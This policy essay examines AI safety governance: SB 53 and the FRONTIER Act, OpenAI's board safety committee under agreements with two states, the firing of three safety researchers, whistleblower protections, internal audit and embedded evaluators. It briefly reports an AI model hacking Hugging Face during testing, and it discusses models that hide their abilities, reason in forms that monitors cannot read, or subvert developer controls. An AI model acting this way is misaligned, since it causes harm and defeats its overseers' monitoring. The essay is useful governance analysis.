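The FRONTIER Act offers its supporters inside companies much less, because nobody knows whether it will pass, and large developers would have a year after passage to publish a framework and arrange their first audit. Suppose a developer would need a $20 million monitoring system to comply, and the bill has a 50% chance of passing soon. If the system takes 12 months to build, the company can wait for the vote and still finish on time. If it takes 18 months, waiting could lead to about 180 days of violations at up to $1 million a day, or up to $180 million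 in fines. With a 50% chance of passage, the expected fines are up to $90 million, far more than the system costs, so the company should start now. Safety staff therefore gain most from a pending law when they can show that preparation would take longer than the law allows.

Legal uncertainty hurts safety teams when a new law might override an existing one. A manager can refuse to spend money on SB 53 because Congress may override it, then refuse to spend money on the FRONTIER Act because Congress hasn't passed it. Safety staff can answer that the two overlap, since both require a published framework and incident reports. They have a harder time defending work that only one of them would require.

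Safety staff can also quote their own leaders. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules and said the company had supported SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois. Lehane also wanted developers to be required to notify an organisation promptly, in writing, if a model broke through that organisation's security during testing and got into protected systems. OpenAI could do this without an act of Congress, and its safety staff can ask why it shouldn't start at once.

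A company can support a law partly because it expects the law to be mild, or to replace stricter ones. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a similar federal agreement. But in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the recent jump in its models' abilities had led it to support some bills it had not endorsed before. If its executives believe this, the models' abilities may be giving the safety team more influence than the fines are.

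## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the two attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had leverage over OpenAI before he sued it. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business in a way that Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could have challenged in court. They agreed not to object after OpenAI promised, among other things, that a committee of the nonprofit's board could block model releases.

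### Why OpenAI needed the states' agreement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, and in 2024 it proposed to end that control. A charity can't simply hand its assets to investors. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

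Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to help. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations pressed Bonta to act. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets to private profit. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced similar commitments the next day. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, which CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion. The foundation also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors.

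### What the committee can review and stop

The memorandum, published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025), lets the Safety and Security Committee oversee "safety and security processes and practices" in the development and deployment of models. This oversight therefore covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the company largely left out of its SB 53 framework.

The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, it could stop the launch because it thought the model was dangerous, without having to decide what an ambiguous sentence in the framework meant.

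The committee's power over training and internal tests is less certain. The memorandum mentions its power to halt only in connection with releases. The company and the nonprofit also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. That right might cover a decision to restart a risky test, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

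### What directors may consider

When OpenAI's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission. Suppose a month's delay would cost shareholders $1 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Directors of most companies could weigh the money against the risk, but OpenAI's directors must disregard the loss to shareholders.

Directors may still consider how delaying a launch would affect the mission. A director could argue that a delay would leave less money for safety research or let a careless rival take the lead. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The rule excludes the crudest argument for a launch but allows the more persuasive ones. It also applies only to directors, not to the executives who decide which questions reach them.

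Because only the mission counts, its wording matters. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the deal's first year, accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping explicit references to safety from its mission. But OpenAI agreed in the memorandum to keep the mission as it was then worded in its certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI. Nobody has publicly defined which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, and that could be a bigger loophole.

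The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company. He can attend its board meetings and must receive everything its directors receive, but if executives keep a problem from the board, he might not hear of it either. The memorandum does not give safety staff a right to contact the committee, or give the committee a say in who leads the safety teams.

### What the attorneys general can do about a breach

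Bonta can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine, so he would probably ask for an order making OpenAI comply. He also reserved all his other legal rights, including his powers over charities. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent.

Some breaches would be easy to prove. For instance, OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and anybody could check whether it had. It would be harder for Bonta to show that directors had considered profit in a safety decision, because he would need evidence of their reasons, and careful directors would not put an improper reason in writing.

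The attorney general also learns more about OpenAI's corporate structure than about its safety. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and must warn him of material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not require such meetings with the Safety and Security Committee or reports of safety incidents.

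Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack under the state's nuisance and unfair competition laws. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If it can prove that, the court may well want to know what the committee had foreseen. Bonta can still enforce the memorandum separately, but the unfair competition law carries financial penalties, and he does not have to prove what any director was thinking.

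### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

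Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant. The critics point out that the public still doesn't know when the delays happened or why. The committee existed before the restructuring, so the agreements may not be the reason for the delays.

The lack of resistance could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the delays were short and did the company little harm. A better test, as with Twitter Blue, would be a long delay to an important model while a rival was launching one.

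The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. If product managers know the committee will ask for certain data, they have a reason to collect it early, and safety staff have a reason to insist on it. Privacy officers got much of their everyday influence from checkpoints like this.

### The critics' doubts

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and still calls it "a major loss for the public". Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) nevertheless describes the outcome as a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, mainly because of the rule that directors consider only the mission.

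Its first worry is that the committee may have too few staff. The committee's members are part-time directors; Kolter, for example, is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. In September the group could find no public evidence that anyone was employed to help the committee oversee the company. A few part-time directors could not investigate every serious incident in as much detail as METR investigated the Hugging Face attack.

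Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI's Superalignment team never had such a right. Because the nonprofit's board has the final say, it is largely responsible if the committee has no staff.

That board may not see a need. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. They may be reading too much into his answer, since the question was about research staff. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description because the nonprofit can halt a launch.

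The critics also object that the two boards have almost the same members. In September, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. By the group's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Altman and the heads of companies that buy its products. Directors who serve on both boards know the business well, and they must take yearly training on their duties to each. But the nonprofit's strongest threat against the company is to remove its directors, and most of the nonprofit's directors would be removing themselves.

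The most serious gap concerns the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings or had any say in restarting the tests on 7 July. If executives told the committee about the warnings and it let the tests resume, it misjudged the danger. If they did not tell it, its power to intervene was of little use. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a timeline of what the committee knew.

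### Christiano's appointment and the missing report

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. Because he does not sit on the company's board, his appointment met the one-year deadline about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* still calls the appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors remain on both boards.

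In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that there is a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term" and that he doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A member who understands the evidence and says this in public will be harder to reassure with a slide presentation. But he is only one part-time director, and he asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

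OpenAI's first annual report on its mission should help them do so. The memorandum requires a fully public report at least once a year, and the restructuring closed in late October 2025. OpenAI had not published a report by September 2026, and it is unclear whether it has since. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover the committee's staff, the delays the committee has required and what executives told it about safety incidents. But the memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

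The committee may soon have better evidence. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If they can take their findings directly to the committee, its members will depend less on the executives they oversee for evidence.

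### Comparison with Facebook's privacy committee

Governments pushed Facebook and OpenAI to give board committees new powers, but in nearly opposite ways. The FTC protected the members of Facebook's committee and the people under it, and arranged for a steady supply of evidence, but didn't give the committee an express power to block a product. The two states secured that power for OpenAI's committee and left out most of the protections and arrangements for evidence.

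| | Facebook's privacy committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | FTC consent order, until about 2040 | Agreements with two states |
| Members | Independent directors only | Chair may not sit on the company's board, but other members may |
| Removal of members | Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove one for doing the job | No stated protection |
| Power over products | None specified | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
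| Power over staff | Approves and removes the privacy officers | None stated |
| Outside evidence | Assessor meets the committee privately every quarter | None required |
| Reports to government | Quarterly certifications, and notice of some data misuse within 30 days | Regular meetings with company and nonprofit leaders |
| Penalty for a breach | Civil penalties | None named |

Facebook's arrangement does more for a privacy officer who disagrees with the chief executive, because the committee protects the officer's job. An OpenAI safety researcher who disagrees with the chief executive depends on the committee asking the right question. But if it does ask, OpenAI's committee can stop the launch, whereas Facebook's has to rely on persuasion and on the records that the FTC may read.

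The memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the attorneys general when OpenAI ignores or bypasses the committee, and they can't act on a breach they never hear about. This probably matters more than the lack of a penalty, since a court ruling against OpenAI before its share sale would be embarrassing enough even without one.

### Why the deal is hard to repeat

Bonta and Jennings got these promises because OpenAI wanted something they could block. Its main rivals need no such approval. Google and Meta are ordinary companies with no charitable assets to protect. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose. The attorney general cannot, because the office represents the beneficiaries of charities, not the people a company has promised to help.

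A rival could voluntarily set up a similar committee, but could also abolish it later. Anthropic already sends some decisions to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, under a policy that the board can change.

The states' leverage over OpenAI has also weakened since the restructuring was completed. They may get some of it back when the company goes public, which it plans to do in 2027 or sooner. If the offering would reduce the rights attached to the nonprofit's special shares, Bonta must get 21 days' notice. But the memorandum gives him no veto and leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up those shares altogether, so he would have to go to court to stop either.

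Attorneys general could try to get similar committees at other developers by suing under general consumer laws and making a committee a term of the settlement. They could do this whatever the company's legal form but, like the FTC with Facebook, only after something had gone wrong.

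## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two OpenAI advisory groups. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. The committee can stop a release, but it has no stated role in deciding who works on the safety teams.

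### Two accounts of the dismissals

Korbak and Balesni both studied how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning, and worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the attack. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

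OpenAI wrote of the three researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also claimed the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

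Korbak, one of the three researchers, says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable. According to the letter from Korbak and colleagues, Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from anything he shared.

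Wang's case involved an executive's email. She says the company gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the recipients or the rules that the researchers broke. It reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had taken part in METR's investigation.

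Reports differ on what OpenAI thought had leaked. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions model designs, while Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and deny being the source of a September article in *The Information* about whether OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor.

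OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, because they could have revealed a leak or cleared the researchers, and many people who work on security use the setting out of habit.

Companies often refuse to discuss why they fired someone, partly to protect that person's privacy and partly to avoid being sued. This could explain why the public doesn't know what the researchers did, but not why Korbak and Balesni say they don't know either, or why OpenAI, as far as outsiders can tell, had not answered Balesni's public invitation to put its concerns to him in writing.

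OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what information was involved. Aschenbrenner later said the main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028. This is Aschenbrenner's account, but it suggests OpenAI staff had disagreed for at least two years about what they could share with outsiders.

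On 29 October 2026, Congressman Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and its security incidents, requesting answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

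The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. So far it has not. METR was among the outside assessors it invited in November. OpenAI also said that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including one to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

### Why outside contacts matter

The privacy officers that Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed got much of their influence from contacts outside their companies. Their profession also had training courses and a shared idea of what a competent privacy office did, so an officer could point out when their company refused to do something that all its rivals did.

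Privacy officers can usually compare methods with other firms without giving away secrets. For example, they can explain to a competitor how to run an impact assessment without showing any customer records. Safety researchers often find it harder to discuss their methods without revealing secrets.

Balesni's work is a good example. If a developer builds a more capable or efficient model that does less of its reasoning in ordinary language and more in numbers that neither people nor monitoring programs can read, its rivals will be under pressure to follow. An agreement not to build such models could prevent this, but the companies would have to agree on which designs it covered, and those designs are among their most valuable secrets. A researcher proposing a limit would have to describe it precisely enough for others to tell whether the company was complying, but not so precisely that the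 description revealed what the company was building.

Security makes this harder. To find out whether agents can escape a test environment, an evaluator needs to know how the environment works, and a hacker would need the same information. The evaluator therefore needs strict security of its own, which may be expensive for a small nonprofit.

The GDPR also binds European data protection officers to confidentiality, but it makes cooperating with the regulator part of their job and lets them consult it on any matter where appropriate. An employer therefore can't treat such contact as disloyalty. Korbak believed that talking to METR was part of his job too, but only OpenAI had given him that task, so OpenAI could decide afterwards that he had done it wrongly. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.

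Many privacy officers are also lawyers, whose profession has rules about when they may break a confidence. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. AI safety researchers have no comparable code and no professional body that could judge whether Korbak's conduct was normal. They can exchange ideas with friends at other companies and at groups like METR and Redwood, but those friendships give them little to cite in a disciplinary meeting.

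### Would the law protect them?

California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a researcher needs a specific legal protection. SB 53 provides one for "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Korbak and Balesni probably qualified, since they studied misalignment and investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang may have qualified too, because safety cases are a way of assessing such risks.

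A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

To be protected under SB 53, the employee must also make the disclosure to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. METR is none of these, and its staff would not qualify even if they worked inside OpenAI, because they would still not be OpenAI employees.

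Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, reached the same conclusion. He wrote that sharing information with outside safety groups "is not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and that it probably shouldn't be (quoted by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three. His reluctance to extend the law is understandable, since anyone, including a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, can start an organisation and call it an AI safety group.

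The researchers could still have a case if they also raised concerns with their managers and can show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. Its lawyers would probably point to the phones and the email account. Balesni has called the dismissals "pretextual", but none of the three appears to have sued.

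The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, who later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, introduced a matching bill in the House with Ted Lieu. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse, as will the FRONTIER Act, if this Congress ends without passing them.

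| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security flaw that could let someone steal AI technology |
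| Who may receive it | California's attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and covered colleagues with power to investigate | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate |
| Private evaluators such as METR | Not included | Not included |
| What a successful employee can get | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

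The federal bill would protect more people and more kinds of reports, and it would add members of Congress as recipients. A researcher could then send Casar the evidence directly, but neither measure would have covered a conversation with Greenblatt.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter that suggests how Congress could change this. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". A law could allow this while limiting the outside organisations to an approved list and requiring them to protect the information they receive. This would address much of the worry about spies and rivals, though someone would have to decide which organisations to approve, and the developers would certainly lobby over it.

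Such a change would still not cover most of what Korbak and Balesni say they were doing. Whistleblower laws protect people who already have reason to think something is dangerous or illegal. Much of a safety researcher's contact with outsiders comes earlier, when the researcher has an odd result and wants to know whether another expert has seen it too. The researcher may need that conversation to find out whether there is a danger to report.

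Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They sometimes protect people who go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Because a confidential talk with METR is not a public disclosure, a worker could in some circumstances have more protection for telling a newspaper than for quietly asking an expert. These rules would seldom help a researcher in San Francisco, however.

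### Protecting people and stopping launches

Even a perfect whistleblower law would not delay a model's release. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The employees needed someone with the power to stop the tests. There is no public evidence that OpenAI punished them for raising the concern, so a law against retaliation would have made little difference.

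SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. This could help a warning reach directors even if a manager wants to suppress it. But a company may train, test and launch a model between quarterly reports, and the directors can read a report without acting on it.

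The two kinds of protection also fail in different ways. An illegally fired employee may win back pay after a year or two in court, long after the model's release. An office that can block a release can act in time, but it may not know there is anything to block if managers can fire the researchers who supply its evidence. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could be in this position. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to it partly for that reason, but by then they had lost access to the company's models and data.

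The three researchers had neither a data protection officer's job security nor the power to stop a product.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could go out of control. NPR reports that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to the decision, and that the resignation caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field within days. By 9 October, CBS News had published a video about testimony by an Anthropic whistleblower, probably Coxon.

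Other things changed quickly too. On 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a global slowdown, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Coxon was not the only cause, because Congress was already asking about Hugging Face and more than a thousand AI employees had signed the July petition. Still, the two OpenAI employees who warned their executives about monitoring seem to have changed nothing before the attack, and the public learned of their warnings only later.

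A resignation is persuasive partly because someone who gives up a well-paid job at a company about to sell shares to the public probably means what they say. Fired employees have a harder time persuading people, even if they are right, because the company can portray them as careless or resentful. OpenAI gave the *Wall Street Journal* its reasons for the dismissals a week before the three researchers published their account. Coxon, who left by choice, could explain the decision first.

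Leaving publicly probably has more influence in Washington than objecting internally, but it is much less clear that it has more influence over any particular model. A former employee can say that the industry is moving too fast, but usually can't reveal the test result that would prove it without breaking a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 refers only to employees, so it is uncertain how much it protects someone who has already left. A former employee's knowledge of the company's models also soon goes out of date.

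Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher objects to six models a year and each objection has a 10% chance of leading to a better safeguard. If the chances are independent, a researcher who stays for three years has about an 85% chance of improving at least one model (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Resigning gives up that chance in exchange for one burst of attention. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. If executives have already decided to ignore the researcher, later objections will do no better than the first, and staying for three years will make the company look more careful than it is.

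Coxon's method also becomes less effective as more people use it. David Robinson published his essay about leaving OpenAI less than a month after Coxon resigned, and two days after the news of the three dismissals. Reporters and politicians will probably pay less attention to the tenth such departure than to the first, unless the person leaving can tell them something new.

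## Proposals for protected safety officers at frontier developers

A protected safety officer is an employee whose appointment, removal, access or reporting line is governed by law, a consent order or the board, so that managers cannot easily overrule or punish them. The officer would stay inside the company, while safety researchers who resign or lose their jobs can no longer see the models that worry them. Facebook's privacy officers and European data protection officers have some of this protection, but most AI developers' published safety frameworks do not mention a comparable post.

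### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI developers for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It scored each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

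The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit.

A company that copied the best provision on each point from its rivals would have scored 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, most developers could appoint a proper risk officer before those methods mature.

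The scores measure companies' documents rather than their practice. OpenAI is not among the four companies credited with a risk officer, although it has employed a head of safety systems. A company could also get credit for a commitment it doesn't keep. xAI promised to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety document. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that was scored, but it has kept the Responsible Scaling Officer.

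### Internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that frontier developers set up a kind of department that large companies already have. Internal auditors check whether a company's risk management works, and report to the board instead of to the managers they check.

Many companies divide risk management into three lines. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second line gives them expert help and challenges their decisions, and the third, internal audit, checks both. At a frontier developer, the first line would be the teams that train and launch models, and the second would be most of the safety team. OpenAI's safety staff build safeguards as well as judge them, so they belong partly to the first line, which makes internal audit more useful.

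Schuett expects internal auditors to find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But a model that hides its abilities may not leave records that an auditor can compare, as fraud usually does.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turn the idea into a plan. They divide the work into three levels:

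- Model-level audits check what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. They give the most direct evidence, but they cost the most, can hold up a launch and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards.
- System-level audits check the controls around the model, such as access limits, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary security auditors can do much of this work.
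- Governance-level audits check who makes decisions and whether warnings reach them. They are the cheapest and their results last longest.

They also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. An auditor who visited once a year would therefore find about three new models each time, so some checks have to be more frequent. To get enough expertise without spreading secrets too widely, they favour a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access.

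A system-level audit could have helped OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who compared a list of tests in progress with a list of what the monitors covered would have seen that nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning on ExploitGym, without needing to know whether the research model was misaligned. The auditor could also have checked what staff did about the June alert.

But internal auditors only advise. They can tell the board that monitoring is inadequate, and the board can do nothing about it.

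If OpenAI and Anthropic list on the New York Stock Exchange, they would need an internal audit function anyway, though they could outsource it. Investors will care mainly about financial controls, so the board would have to add catastrophic risk to the audit plan.

### Named officers in Anthropic's proposal and the EU code

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a 2025 outline for legislation, would make each large developer name a corporate officer primarily responsible for carrying out its own framework. The company would have to certify publicly that it had complied, and an attorney general could seek penalties for material violations. SB 53, which California passed later that year, requires a developer's framework to cover internal governance but does not require a named officer.

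Naming an officer lets regulators question a specific person, but the company can also blame that person. The outline doesn't protect the officer from dismissal, guarantee them access to models or give them any say over a launch. It allows the company 30 days to correct a violation, which is reasonable for a missing document, but a model can do a lot of harm in that time.

The EU code of practice is more detailed. Commitment 8 splits responsibility for serious risks into four jobs. A board committee or another independent body oversees the risks, and executives manage them. At least one senior executive supports and monitors this work, and somebody such as the head of internal audit checks that it is adequate. Gomez and colleagues note that the results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but that the company decides how to organise the checking.

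Under the code, the executive who monitors the work cannot also be responsible for research or product development. That seems to rule out Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, and Jared Kaplan, if he is still both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Either company can give the monitoring job to someone else, so neither executive's combined role necessarily breaks the code.

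Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not dismiss or otherwise punish workers for giving the authorities information about serious risks. But the code sets no special rules for removing the monitoring executive, and a developer can decline to sign it, as Meta did.

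### Did Altman keep his promise?

Another proposal is to bring in evaluators whom the developer doesn't employ. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman promised the same day that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access".

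Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside testers inside AI companies. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the problem at Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and how its staff react to warnings, which a tester can't learn about from the model alone.

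By mid-October, Anthropic had given a METR team such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which would give the company time to fix problems before the assessors published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set its own conditions for both companies. In October the three dismissed researchers, Korbak and colleagues, urged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise.

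The four assessors OpenAI invited in November are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

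Transluce's access to OpenAI is much narrower than an employee's, and Transluce itself calls the two "not comparable". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project covering a handful of models and selected tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although one of those did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

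Conversations with staff are limited too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

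OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors because OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's commitment.

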